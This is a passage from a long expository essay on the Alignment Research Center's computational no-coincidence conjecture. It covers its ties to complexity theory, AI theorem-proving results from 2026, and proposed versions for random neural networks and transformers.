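Reversing V's answers gives a test that accepts a large set of circuits, none of which has P. But this test accepts a circuit only if V rejects it with every possible advice string, and this has no obvious short certificate. The reversed test is therefore in coNP, whereas Rudich's conjecture is about tests with short certificates for acceptance. This comparison does not show that either conjecture implies the other or its negation.

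Rudich also allows the test to use a separate circuit for each input length, while V has to be a single algorithm for all sizes. Krajíček (2026), in *Failure of the strong feasible disjunction property*, thinks this difference is important. He would not call any hypothesis that limits large unrestricted circuits plausible in advance, because so little is known about their power, and prefers to call such hypotheses "consistent" with present knowledge. Refuting ARC's conjecture would only require proving limits on single algorithms.

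### Hard statements that nobody should find surprising

A generator G is a proof complexity generator against a proof system if the system has no short proof of "y is not an output of G" for any string y. This is much stricter than Rudich's requirement for demi-bits, which allows short proofs for a small fraction of strings. Ren and colleagues show that if demi-bits generators with enough extra output bits exist, then every proof system has a proof complexity generator against it. They describe this as turning average-case hardness into best-case hardness, since even the easiest statement of this form is hard to prove. Krajíček gives a simplified proof of a related result by Ilango, in which a single generator works against all proof systems.

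Li, Ren and Zhong (2026), in *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator*, found an even simpler construction. They start with a demi-bits generator G with 10n output bits and keep a random subset of those bits. With constant probability, the shortened generator is a proof complexity generator. Their proof has three steps:

1. Call a string hard if the proof system has no short proof that it is not an output of G. Because G is a demi-bits generator, the hard strings make up at least a constant fraction of all strings.
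2. Choose a set of positions in the string. The hard strings shatter this set if every possible pattern of bits in those positions occurs in some hard string. A lemma by Alain Pajor says that any collection of strings shatters at least as many sets of positions as it has members. A random set of positions is therefore shattered with constant probability.
3. Suppose that the hard strings shatter the positions we kept, and that the system has a short proof that some pattern y is not an output of the shortened generator. Some hard string z contains y in those positions. The proof about y would also show that z is not an output of G, which contradicts the hardness of z.

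If demi-bits exist, there are large families of true statements of the form "no input with this property exists" that have no short proofs. Property P has the same form, so this is further evidence against requiring reasons to be efficient proofs.

But the statements about generators are unsurprising. When a generator has far more output bits than input bits, almost every string lies outside its range, so we should expect "y is not an output" to be true before we know anything else about y. This short heuristic argument is convincing even if no short proof exists. These results therefore support ARC's decision not to require proofs, but they give no example of an outrageous coincidence without a reason.

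We can also try to turn the hard statements into a counterexample. "Some input makes G output y" can be written as a formula, which is unsatisfiable if y is not an output of G. In that case, the construction that proves P coNP-hard turns the formula into a reversible circuit that has P. For a suitable generator G, a given proof system may have no short proof that the circuit has P. The circuit is still not a counterexample, because V can accept it on the grounds that it leaves all but one of the last n wires untouched.

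Someone could hide those wires with random rewriting of the kind Canetti and colleagues propose. The advice string could then record the original circuit and the changes, as for other obfuscated circuits, and V would accept because of the original's form, without checking whether it has P. Rewriting preserves the circuit's function, so every circuit accepted this way leaves n − 1 of the last n bits unchanged on every input. If a random circuit's output is close to uniform, the probability that it leaves those bits unchanged on a given input is only about 2^(−(n−1)). V would therefore accept very few random circuits this way.

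A similar reply works against any single efficient recipe that always produces circuits with P, because the recipe's random choices can serve as advice. The reply could fail for a recipe that occasionally produces circuits without P, but only if those circuits include more than 1% of random circuits. Otherwise, a counterexample would have to consist of circuits that no such recipe produces. This fits Aaronson's suspicion that the reason for P may be hidden even when nobody deliberately hid it.

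## Whether people or machines could prove or refute it

### A disproof would show that P and NP differ

Nobody can refute the conjecture without also solving the P versus NP problem, provided that property P is rare among random circuits. The argument has four steps:

1. The question of whether a circuit has property P is in coNP.
2. Suppose that NP = coNP. The question is then in NP too, so some polynomial-time verifier accepts a circuit, given a suitable short advice string, exactly when the circuit has the property.
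3. This verifier accepts every circuit with the property and no others. If at most 1% of random circuits have the property, it accepts at most 1% of them, and the conjecture is true.
4. So if the conjecture is false, NP and coNP differ. The classes P and NP then differ as well. Reversing the answers of a polynomial-time algorithm gives another polynomial-time algorithm, so if P equaled NP, NP would equal coNP.

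Rarity matters only in step 3, and the pairwise independence argument makes it very likely. De Bona's version of the conjecture does not require rarity, because only mistakes on circuits without the property count, and an exact verifier makes none.

A proof that P and NP differ is not known to be enough to refute the conjecture. Someone with such a proof would still have to show that NP and coNP differ, and then rule out every verifier that is wrong about up to 1% of random circuits. As far as anyone knows, a proof of the conjecture would leave open whether P equals NP and whether NP equals coNP.

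Complexity theorists have shown that many of their methods cannot settle P versus NP. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了*, describes three such results. A 1975 theorem rules out methods that only simulate algorithms and construct a problem on which each algorithm fails. A 1994 result shows that most of the usual ways of proving that a problem needs large circuits would also break pseudorandom generators if they were strong enough to separate P from NP. A 2008 result shows that adding algebraic techniques to the methods ruled out in 1975 is not enough.

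A disproof of ARC's conjecture would have to overcome all three, since it would include a proof that P and NP differ. According to the same article, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow said in June 2026 that nobody had a viable approach. He advised challengers to start by proving that satisfiability has no quadratic-time algorithm, and predicted that they would fail at that too.

### Why there may be no proof

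The Alignment Research Center does not expect a proof either. It thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, meaning that ZFC neither proves nor refutes it. ZFC is the standard list of axioms for set theory, and mathematicians can derive nearly all their theorems from it.

To prove the conjecture, someone would have to show that some verifier V accepts every circuit with property P, including any that have it purely by luck. Such luck is extraordinarily unlikely once n reaches 17. Finitely many lucky circuits would not make the conjecture false, because V could include a list of them, but a proof would have to rule out infinitely many. ARC expects this to be impossible "despite the incredible implausibility". Dyson's claim about reversed powers of two is similar, since the only case for it is also that a counterexample would take extraordinary luck.

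ARC's expectation is a judgment, and statements of this kind are sometimes proved. The Riemann hypothesis now has a proof, as Snider notes in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (2026). It implies that the number of primes up to any point stays about as close to its expected value as it would in a random sequence. But the primes are a single sequence with much known structure, while the conjecture is about all reversible circuits. These circuits can carry out any computation, so they may have no common structure for a proof to use.

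Even if the conjecture is independent of ZFC, it is still either true or false. For a particular verifier with stated limits on its running time and advice length, a finite calculation can check whether it works on circuits of a given size by going through every circuit, input and advice string. If the verifier failed at some size, ZFC could prove that it failed. So if ZFC cannot refute the claim that the verifier works at every size, the claim is true.

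This also makes it unlikely that anyone will prove such a claim independent of ZFC. A proof that ZFC cannot refute the claim would show that the verifier works, so it would have to rule out luck, which is just as hard as before.

Researchers can prove independence for some other statements about computation. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, and the busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states can take before it halts. In 2016 Aaronson and Adam Yedidia showed that ZFC cannot determine BB(8000). Aaronson (2026) reports in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* and neighboring blog posts that Jeffrey Ketchersid used Claude agents in October 2026 to lower the number of states to 335, and that Elliot Glazer soon lowered it to 230. These proofs use a machine that halts only if ZFC contradicts itself. ARC expects independence for a reason unrelated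 to ZFC's consistency, which is that luck is difficult to exclude.

ARC still thinks it is realistic to find a particular verifier V that probably satisfies the conjecture, even if nobody can ever prove that it does. Part of the claim may be easy to prove. For example, the compression verifier automatically satisfies the 99% condition. People could come to believe the rest of the claim, that V accepts every circuit with property P, the way they believe that the hash function SHA-256 is secure. Nobody has proved SHA-256 secure, but many people have tried to break it and failed. Confidence in V would grow similarly if people kept finding new ways to construct circuits with property P and V accepted all of those circuits.

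### What a counterexample would have to look like

This evidence would be weaker than it seems, because any circuit that someone constructs efficiently comes with an explanation. Suppose a skeptic presents a program that reads a short random seed and outputs a circuit in polynomial time. The skeptic has proved that every output has property P, and the circuits look just like random ones. We can extend any verifier to handle the whole family:

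1. The advice string contains the seed.
2. V runs the skeptic's program on the seed.
3. V accepts if the output is exactly the circuit C.

V now accepts every circuit in the family. It makes no new mistakes, because everything the program outputs has property P.

One verifier can handle many such families at once. The advice string can contain the skeptic's program and proof as well as the seed. V checks the proof, runs the program and compares the output with C. The proof is about the program, so it does not get longer as the circuits grow. This verifier accepts every family of this kind, including those nobody has thought of yet, as long as the program finishes within V's time limit.

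Because verifiers have a time limit, the skeptic can choose a different family of circuits for each one. If V may take s³ steps on a circuit of size s, the skeptic can use a program that takes s⁴ steps to produce the circuit. A verifier allowed s⁵ steps could run that program, but the skeptic could then use one that takes s⁶ steps. To refute the conjecture this way, the skeptic would have to show that for every verifier V there is a slower program whose circuits V can't recognize by some faster method without accepting too many random circuits.

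A disproof might also be non-constructive. For example, someone could show that any verifier satisfying the conjecture would make it possible to do something provably impossible. It would follow that every verifier with few false positives misses some circuit with property P, but the proof would not have to identify one, so it might provide no program or seed to put in the advice string.

The last possibility is a circuit that only a very long search can find. For any verifier, we can define the alphabetically first circuit of a given size that has property P but that the verifier rejects with every advice string. That one sentence describes the circuit, if it exists, but finding it could mean trying exponentially many circuits, inputs and advice strings, too many for the verifier to check in the time it is allowed. Aaronson's suspicion that the reason for property P may be hidden by default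 is most plausible for circuits like these.

Computers cannot settle the conjecture by searching for one bad circuit, because V could simply add it to its list.

### Tasks that suit machines

Several smaller tasks suit machines better, because someone can check the result.

One approach is to look for small circuits with unfamiliar structure. Listing all circuits is hopeless, since ARC's distribution contains about 7 × 10^40 of them even at n = 2. A SAT solver, a program that tries to satisfy a list of logical conditions, can search more selectively. The solver finds a circuit that has no hits among the inputs tried so far. Another program then runs the circuit on all relevant inputs. If this program finds a hit, it adds that input to the solver's conditions, and the process repeats.

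The most useful circuits would be large enough to make property P an outrageous coincidence but small enough to test fully. At n = 12, there are 7,140 ways to choose three of the 36 wires and 40,320 gates to put on them, so specifying each gate takes about 28 bits. A random permutation has property P with probability about 2^(−5,900), so we should expect no circuit with 200 gates or fewer to have it by chance. Testing a circuit fully takes only about 17 million runs.

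When ARC sampled small circuits at random, it would nearly always have found the most common kinds of structure. A solver can exclude these, for example by requiring that no wire passes only through gates that copy or flip its bit. The search would succeed if it found a circuit that has property P because of a structure nobody had described, or if it proved that no such circuit exists up to a certain size. If neither people nor programs could explain a circuit it found, skeptics would have a first concrete example. Many of the circuits would compute the same permutation in different ways. Jordan's theorem implies that no efficient method can always detect such duplicates unless P equals NP, but direct comparison often works for circuits this small.

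Machines could also attack proposed verifiers, as cryptanalysts attack ciphers. An attacker can easily confirm that a verifier accepts too many random circuits. If it generates 1,000 random circuits and finds advice strings that make the verifier accept 50 of them, the true share it accepts is almost certainly above the 1% limit. Showing that a verifier misses a circuit with property P is harder, because the attacker has to rule out every advice string. The designers could repair a verifier that missed such a circuit, but each repair might make it accept more random circuits. If repairs kept pushing that share above 1%, this would be evidence against the conjecture.

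Another target is a verifier that makes the conjecture true for an uninteresting reason, by running the circuit on chosen inputs without examining its gates. ARC considers the conjecture more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than false for one. Yet a verifier of this kind could not work if it had to deal with permutations in general:

1. Take a random permutation, which has about 2^n hits. Remove each hit by swapping its output with the output of an input chosen at random from those that neither end in n zeros nor give an output that does.
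2. The new permutation has property P, so V must accept it with some advice string. Suppose V runs it on q inputs.
3. Nothing in the new permutation shows which inputs were part of a swap, so the advice string cannot direct V to them. Each input that V tries has a chance of at most about 2^(−n) of being one.
4. If V tries none of the swapped inputs, it gets the same results from the original permutation, and accepts that too.

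With n = 50 and a million runs, V would accept all but about one in a billion random permutations. A verifier based on sampling would therefore have to exploit some difference between real circuits and random permutations. For example, circuits made only of Toffoli gates leave an all-zeros input unchanged. Machines could search systematically for such differences. The search would succeed if it produced a verifier and a proof that the verifier satisfies both conditions of the conjecture.

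A more ambitious goal is a conditional disproof, which would show that the conjecture is false if some widely accepted assumption is true. The assumption would have to imply that NP and coNP differ. This would also settle P versus NP, so a conditional disproof would not require solving that problem first. Most cryptographic assumptions are not known to imply that NP and coNP differ, because they are about what algorithms can do without advice. For example, Winer notes that most cryptographers believe in indistinguishability obfuscation, which would hide everything about a program except its input-output behavior from any polynomial-time observer. But V's advice string can contain the obfuscator's random choices, which such an observer doesn't have.

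Aaronson mentions the stronger conjecture that V does not need advice, which can be disproved under an assumption about obfuscation. The assumption is that the obfuscation method of Canetti and colleagues makes a circuit that flips every bit indistinguishable from a random circuit. A verifier without advice would have to accept all these obfuscated circuits and at most 1% of random ones, so it could tell them apart, contradicting the assumption. Disproving ARC's conjecture this way would require an assumption that holds even against observers with advice, as Rudich's conjecture about demi-bits does.

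A disproof of ARC's conjecture that relied on an unproven assumption would also fail if that assumption were refuted. Theorists have based many conditional results on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that solving formulas with three variables per clause takes time exponential in the number of variables, n. Aaronson reports that an OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm that takes about exp(n/√(log n)) steps, which is slightly less than exponential.

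Machines can write formal proofs in Lean of the simpler results around the conjecture, such as the triangle-counting theorem and its extension to permanents. They could also formalize De Bona's amplification argument and the proof that deciding property P is coNP-hard. Formalizing the hardness proof would have exposed the reversed footnote in ARC's post. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes a much larger project by the AI safety startup Resolution. One researcher worked with AI agents on a 112-page plan, and the agents then formalized resolution of singularities, a major theorem in geometry, in about a week. They wrote about 600,000 lines of Lean and used an estimated $135,000 worth of AI output.

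When OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* came out in August 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that a mathematician must still confirm that each formal statement proved in Lean matches the open problem. A mismatch is a serious risk for the no-coincidence conjecture, because a careless choice of gates makes the statement trivially true. An AI system given that version could return a valid proof that doesn't settle the intended conjecture.

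ARC also needs new toy cases. Winer admits that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem that involves identifying structure and using it to correct an estimate. He says good examples in simple models of computation would be a huge win, and continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

### What AI provers had achieved by December 2026

By December 2026, AI systems had solved many problems far better known than the computational no-coincidence conjecture. In October, OpenAI released 372 results from an internal model. According to Aaronson, OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, so it solved roughly 10%, and each solved problem took an average of about three hours of computation. The results included a proof, with a Lean certificate, of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that for certain systems of equations, it is NP-hard to satisfy even 1% of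 the equations when 99% can be satisfied together.

OpenAI's release also included an algorithm that computes the Fourier transform in very slightly fewer than n log n steps. A day earlier, as Aaronson reports, Virginia Williams and Josh Alman had published faster algorithms for two other standard problems, using a crucial idea from an Anthropic model. The first problem, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the second is to find the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. The new algorithms take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps, respectively, which refutes half-century-old conjectures that essentially n² and n³ steps are necessary.

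These algorithms show how to do something efficiently, but a disproof would have to rule out any efficient algorithm. The Unique Games proof comes closer because it is about hardness, but NP-hardness rules out an efficient algorithm only if P and NP differ. AI systems had made much less visible progress on proving unconditional limits on all efficient algorithms. Aaronson notes that OpenAI's list included neither P ≠ NP nor the seemingly far more modest claim that some problems with exponentially long certificates have no polynomial-size circuits. He adds that this was "surely not for lack of trying".

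P versus NP was still open in late November, when The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) described it as a major unsolved question. In *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, Basu and Sabin (2026) reported talk of discoveries too dangerous to publish, but they too discussed a solution to P versus NP as not yet found.

Many of the best-known AI successes in mathematics have been counterexamples. In May 2026, an OpenAI model refuted Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture about points in the plane, according to Quanta Magazine. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 in July to refute the Jacobian conjecture, which says that polynomial maps satisfying a certain condition always have polynomial inverses. Anyone can check a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with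 algebra, but no single circuit could refute ARC's conjecture.

Other AI refutations are more encouraging for anyone hoping to disprove the no-coincidence conjecture. *Low-Norm Nullstellensatz Hypothesis for the AND Code is False* (Jin, 2026) refutes a hypothesis that other researchers had proposed at a theory conference the same year. The hypothesis said that certain polynomials can always be broken down into simple parts without very large coefficients. Jin proves that the coefficients sometimes have to be exponentially large, and credits ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with the core idea. So AI can help refute a new conjecture in theoretical computer science soon after its publication, even when the refutation requires a general lower bound.

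As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that anyone had tried an AI system on the no-coincidence conjecture. The nearest case is the refutation of another ARC conjecture, that an estimator based on a computation's structure can always do strictly better than random sampling. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample just as they were about to publish roughly six months of work. They verified the counterexample in Lean and concluded that it was a fundamental obstacle, not a loophole in the wording.

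This counterexample applies to a version of the conjecture that counts how often an algorithm queries its input. Researchers can often prove limits on queries without unproven assumptions. Hilton and colleagues say that refuting the original version, which counts all computation, may require assuming that some problem is computationally hard. The no-coincidence conjecture could likewise have an unconditional result in a simplified setting and a conditional one for real circuits. The argument about verifiers that only run a permutation on chosen inputs is an easy unconditional result in a simplified setting, but it doesn't cover verifiers that read the circuit.

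The lack of a proof or disproof is weak evidence either way. If the conjecture is true but independent of ZFC, even a perfect theorem prover working from those axioms would never prove it. If it is false, disproving it would require proving that P ≠ NP. A long, unsuccessful search for conditional disproofs would be stronger evidence, because those face neither obstacle.

Recent AI proofs bear indirectly on Gowers's principle. In October 2026 an OpenAI model produced an eight-page proof that Landau-Siegel zeros, a hypothetical exception to the generalized Riemann hypothesis, do not exist. 凤凰网 reports that mathematicians soon shortened the proof to five pages, after failing to solve the problem for decades. A statement can therefore have a short reason that experts have long failed to find. This makes it slightly less worrying that ARC's team knew of no simple argument for the Hadamard conjecture.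 But the problems AI has solved are a biased sample, since they exclude any whose solutions are too long to find.

Hilton expects AI to surpass people at purely formal problems, such as proving theorems, before the end of the decade. He does not expect it to solve every problem at once, because there are so many possible proofs that extra computation eventually brings few new results. In light of the counterexample, Hilton and colleagues consider it a strategic mistake for ARC to have spent about a person-year on a formal problem that AI predictably had a good chance of solving soon.

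In a guest post on Aaronson's blog, the theorists Pravesh Kothari, Raghu Meka and Prasad Raghavendra argue that people will remain central to creating definitions, questions and theories. They propose a conference track for short papers that would supply Lean certificates instead of written proofs, so that reviewers would judge only the ideas. A candidate verifier would suit this track well, because Lean could certify how rarely the verifier accepts random circuits, while reviewers judged whether its advice strings amount to reasons. Since the counterexample, ARC has similarly shifted more effort to conceptual work, writing, and infrastructure for more capable AI systems.

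## Carrying the conjecture over to neural networks

The conjecture is about reversible circuits, but ARC wants to explain neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies an activation function to the sum. Because computers store weights with limited precision, a network can be translated into a circuit, and into a reversible circuit if there are spare wires.

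This translation doesn't carry the conjecture over to networks. V only has to reject 99% of random circuits, and a circuit that simulates a network layer by layer doesn't look like a random one. V could therefore accept every such circuit without checking what the network does. A version of the conjecture about networks needs random networks as its baseline.

According to Aaronson, Christiano phrased his question in terms of reversible circuits because random neural networks were difficult to deal with. With some common activation functions, a deep random network gives almost the same output on every input. ARC gave up ordinary Boolean circuits because of the same problem.

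### When random networks behave like random functions

In October 2025, John Dunbar, an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin, and Aaronson worked out which activation functions avoid this problem. Their theorem is about very wide networks with random Gaussian weights, scaled so that the sum entering each neuron has variance 1. As such a network gets deeper, its outputs on any inputs that are not multiples of each other become nearly independent exactly when the activation function σ is nonlinear and σ(z) averages 0 over a Gaussian z with mean 0 and variance 1.

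The proof follows two inputs through the network and tracks how strongly their values are correlated:

1. In a very wide layer, each neuron adds up many small random contributions. Its sums for the two inputs are therefore jointly normal, and their correlation k describes the whole relationship between them.
2. The correlation in the next layer depends only on k. It is C(k) = E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)] / E[σ(z)²], where z₁ and z₂ are standard Gaussians with correlation k.
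3. Any reasonable σ is a sum of Hermite polynomials, σ = a₀He₀ + a₁He₁ + a₂He₂ + ..., the first four of which are 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. They are useful here because the average of Heᵢ(z₁)Heⱼ(z₂) is i! × kⁱ if i = j, and 0 otherwise.
4. All the cross terms therefore vanish, leaving C(k) = (a₀² + a₁²k + 2a₂²k² + 6a₃²k³ + ...) / E[σ(z)²]. None of the coefficients is negative, and they add up to 1.
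5. The coefficient a₀ is the mean of σ, and C(0) = a₀² / E[σ(z)²]. A correlation of 0 therefore stays at 0 exactly when the mean is zero.
6. If σ has zero mean and is nonlinear, C(k) contains at least one term in k² or a higher power. Such a term is smaller than k would be when k is between 0 and 1, so C(k) is less than k and the correlation shrinks in every layer. Negative correlations shrink towards 0 in the same way.

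The function σ(z) = z² − 1 is the Hermite polynomial He₂, so C(k) = k². If two inputs start with a correlation of 0.9, their correlations in the next six layers are 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19, 0.03 and 0.001.

Without the −1, the function has mean 1 and the map becomes C(k) = (1 + 2k²)/3. The correlation between two inputs then rises from 0 to 0.33, 0.41 and 0.44, and approaches 0.5 as the map is repeated. At a correlation of 0.5, the two outputs are both negative in a given position with probability 1/3 instead of 1/4.

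If the mean is not zero, the slope of C at k = 1 determines the value the correlation converges to. If the slope is 1 or less, all inputs become perfectly correlated. If it is greater than 1, the correlation converges to a value between 0 and 1.

| Activation function | Mean | C(0) | Slope at k = 1 | Final correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z² − 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| z² | 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.5 |
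| ReLU | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU minus 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 1.47 | 0 |
| tanh | 0 | 0 | 1.18 | 0 |

ReLU, a very common activation function, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. When two unrelated inputs pass through a random ReLU network, the correlation between their activations rises to 0.32, 0.49, 0.60, 0.68 and 0.74 over the next five layers. In a deep network, the outputs for all inputs point in nearly the same direction. Either almost all inputs or almost none therefore produce an output with only negative entries, depending on the weights.

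Subtracting the mean of ReLU, 1/√(2π) or about 0.40, solves the problem. Aaronson gives the shift as 1/√π in his talk, but with that value the correlation would settle near 0.29. He also says the usual sigmoid has zero mean. This is true of tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1, but not of the logistic sigmoid, whose values lie between 0 and 1.

Linear functions fail for a different reason. If σ(z) is a multiple of z, then C(k) = k, and the correlation never changes.

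### The conjecture for random networks

Dunbar and Aaronson use this result to state a version of the conjecture for neural networks. The network has tanh activations, n inputs, n outputs and n neurons in each hidden layer, and its depth is proportional to log n. Its weights are random Gaussians. The rare property is that no input of 1s and −1s gives an output whose entries are all negative. The two conditions on V stay the same, with random networks in place of random circuits.

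The depth has to grow because some inputs are very similar. Two inputs that differ in one place out of n start with a correlation of 1 − 2/n. With tanh, each layer widens the gap between this correlation and 1 by about 18% at first, so separating the two inputs takes a number of layers proportional to log n. Once the correlation is small, each layer multiplies it by about 0.93. Reducing the correlation from 0.999 to 0.001 takes roughly 130 layers.

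As written, however, the conjecture has too few inputs. If the network behaves like a random function, each of the 2^n inputs gives an all-negative output with probability 2^(−n), so about 37% of random networks have the property by chance. The same would be true of reversible circuits with only 2n wires. V can't accept all of these networks without breaking the 99% condition.

The version in Aaronson's talk has 2n inputs and n outputs. The expected number of input settings that make every output negative is then 2^n, and the probability of having none is about e^(−2^n), as for ARC's circuits. But the inputs are 0s and 1s, and a tanh network without bias terms maps the all-zeros input to all zeros. Aaronson asks for at least one positive output on every input, so no such network could have the property. Using 1s and −1s for the 2n inputs avoids this problem and keeps the expected number at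 2^n.

In this corrected version, the property is again too unlikely to occur by chance. With n = 20, ten layers of weights and 16 bits per weight, specifying the network takes about 70,000 bits, while a random function has the property with probability about 2^(−1,500,000). Some networks do have the property for a simple reason. If two output neurons have exactly opposite weights, one output is always the negative of the other, so they can't both be negative. The advice string could name the two neurons, and V could compare their weights.

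The theorem excludes inputs that are multiples of each other, so an input whose opposite is also in the set needs separate treatment. With tanh and no bias terms, negating an input negates its outputs, so an input gives only negative outputs exactly when its opposite gives only positive ones. The expected number of inputs with only negative outputs stays the same, since each input still has probability 2^(−n) of giving them.

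Dunbar and Aaronson propose their conjecture as the right counterpart of ARC's for neural networks, but they are agnostic about whether it is true. The theorem is meant to make that question meaningful without settling it.

### How wide the networks have to be

The theorem relies on an approximation that expands the distribution of the neurons' values in powers of 1/n and keeps only the first terms. The approximation works for networks that are, in Aaronson's words, "exponentially wider than they are deep", which fits a depth proportional to log n. In a network of limited width, some dependence between the outputs remains, and it shrinks only polynomially as n grows. Gay and colleagues proved that the dependence is exponentially small for random reversible circuits. Dunbar and Aaronson note that networks may need exponentially large width to make it that small.

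The difference affects whether anyone can prove that the property is rare. For circuits, pairwise independence was enough, because it kept the variance of the number of hits small. In a network of width n, two inputs that are uncorrelated on average over all choices of weights still have a correlation of around 1/√n, positive or negative, for any particular choice. Even this small correlation can have a large effect, because an all-negative output involves n entries at once. If the correlation is ρ, the probability that both outputs are all negative is about (1 + 2ρ/π)^n times what it would be for independent outputs. With n = 1,000 and ρ = 0.03, the factor is more than a hundred million.

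Negative correlations reduce the probability, but not enough to offset the increase from positive ones, because weights that make ρ positive dominate the average. The variance is too large for Chebyshev's inequality to give a useful bound. The property may still be rare in these networks, but the proof used for circuits can't show it.

The 99% condition probably doesn't require exponential width. If the hidden layers had many more than n² neurons, ρ would usually be far below 1/n, and the factor would be close to 1. With enough layers to separate similar inputs, the argument for circuits should work again. Such networks are still polynomial in size, so the conjecture could be restated for them without giving V exponential time.

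### A version for transformers

A trained network is remarkable for what it does well, not for avoiding all-negative outputs. ARC's example of a surprising property is that a model such as GPT-4 has a far lower loss, a measure of how badly it predicts each next piece of text, on its training data than a random network would.

A reader of the Alignment Research Center's post suggested making this the subject of a conjecture, so that the abstract statement would imply the result that ARC wants. The reader's sketch is about transformers, the networks behind large language models. It starts with a computable process that generates random text with significantly lower entropy than uniformly random text, so the text is partly predictable. A transformer T has the property if its average loss in predicting this text is low. As in the circuit version, a deterministic polynomial-time verifier V must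 accept every T with the property, given suitable advice, and must reject 99% of random transformers whatever the advice.

The reader points out that V cannot ignore the advice and just test T on a few texts. The property is about average loss, so a transformer can have it and still predict badly on those texts. A deterministic verifier with a fixed set of test texts would wrongly reject such a transformer, violating the first condition, which allows no exceptions.

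This rules out a verifier that ignores the advice, but V could also let the advice choose the texts. Suppose that the process turns m random bits into a text:

1. V contains a fixed list of k pseudorandom strings, each m bits long.
2. The advice is another string u of m bits. V flips the bits of each string on the list wherever u has a 1, and runs the process on the results to produce k texts.
3. V accepts if T's average loss on these texts is within the limit that counts as low.

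The loss that V measures, averaged over every possible u, equals T's true average loss. If the true average is within the limit, at least one u must give a measured loss within the limit, so V accepts every transformer with the property.

Random transformers should nearly always fail. Suppose a random transformer's loss is more than twice the limit on all but one text in a thousand. It can then pass only if at least half of the k texts are among these exceptions. There are 2^m choices of u, but with k = m, the expected number that meet this condition is below 2^(−2m).

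If random transformers do predict this badly, the sketched conjecture is true, but V does not use the weights and provides no explanation. The conjecture is weak because we can measure average loss by sampling. ARC's property P and the all-negative property do not have this problem because they concern inputs too rare to find by sampling. A better conjecture for transformers would probably need a similar property, such as never making a certain mistake on any text in a very large set.

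### From random networks to trained ones

Even a proof of the corrected network conjecture might reveal little about trained models. V only has to reject random networks, so it could accept any network whose weights show clear signs of training, whether or not the network has the surprising property. A verifier for circuits could accept every circuit that simulates a network for the same reason.

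Averaging over networks also differs from analysing one of them. Dunbar and Aaronson fix the inputs and let the weights vary, which shows how a typical random network behaves. V receives one particular network and has to identify what is special about it. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC call this distinction critical in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). Their algorithms take the weights of a particular MLP (multilayer perceptron, the plain layered kind of network described above) and estimate its average output over random inputs.

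This is the closest follow-up from 2026. It cites Dunbar and Aaronson but does not try to settle their conjecture, and its guarantees hold only for networks with random weights. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their guarantees stop applying once the small network is partly trained.

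Training breaks the independence assumption that makes random networks tractable. It adjusts the weights together to reduce the loss, so a single correlation k no longer describes how two inputs are related. In a discussion of *ARC progress update matching sampling*, one participant notes that trained deep networks lack the jointly Gaussian behaviour of random ones. ARC's post *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the estimation problem to a proof by induction, with random networks as part of the base case and trained networks as the inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder.

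One idea for that step, which ARC describes in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, is that the advice could specify a more structured distribution of weights, from which the trained network looks like a random draw. This distribution would also compress the weights efficiently. It would give a no-coincidence conjecture a more relevant baseline, since V would have to distinguish a trained network with a surprising property from other networks with the same known structure. Wu and colleagues expect that finding the structure will probably require access to the network's training history.

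The structure may also be very large. Another reader asked the Alignment Research Center (ARC) whether a network's having learned a compressed lookup table of its training data would count as an explanation of its low loss. ARC replied that its best guess at an explanation is a model of the distribution of the network's internal activity. Such a model would include learned regularities, such as that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". This explanation could contain much of what the network has learned and still be short by the conjecture's standard, which allows any polynomial length.

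## Whether explanations can be found, and the attempt to beat sampling

The conjecture says only that a suitable advice string exists, even if nobody could feasibly find it. A company that wants to know how its model might fail needs an explanation it can afford to compute. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) aims to find explanations in no more time than it takes to train the model, up to a constant factor. If the two took equally long, the total cost would double, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

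### Christiano's second bet

Christiano's second bet in *Returning to ARC* is that explaining a computational phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Working by hand, mathematicians have found thousands of phenomena and reliably explained them. Gradient descent, which trains a network by adjusting its weights in small steps to reduce the loss, now finds much more complex behavior. He hopes that gradient descent could find the explanations too, if researchers knew how to set up the search.

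ARC's most ambitious goals require more than winning this bet, and Christiano already gives the bet less than even odds. ARC would also have to explain trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the method to models trained on real-world data, and use the explanations to answer questions that it cannot answer by sampling. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving all this before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He also thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months. ARC is prepared to abandon any method that does not scale as well as training does.

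The history of mathematics supports this bet less clearly than it supports the first. Chebyshev found his bias among the primes by counting, but nobody explained its strength until 1994, so the explanation was much harder to find than the phenomenon. Unlike the primes, though, a trained network is built in steps that researchers can observe. Each step changes the weights by a known amount in response to known data, so researchers could develop an explanation as the model trains.

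### Objections from a former ARC researcher

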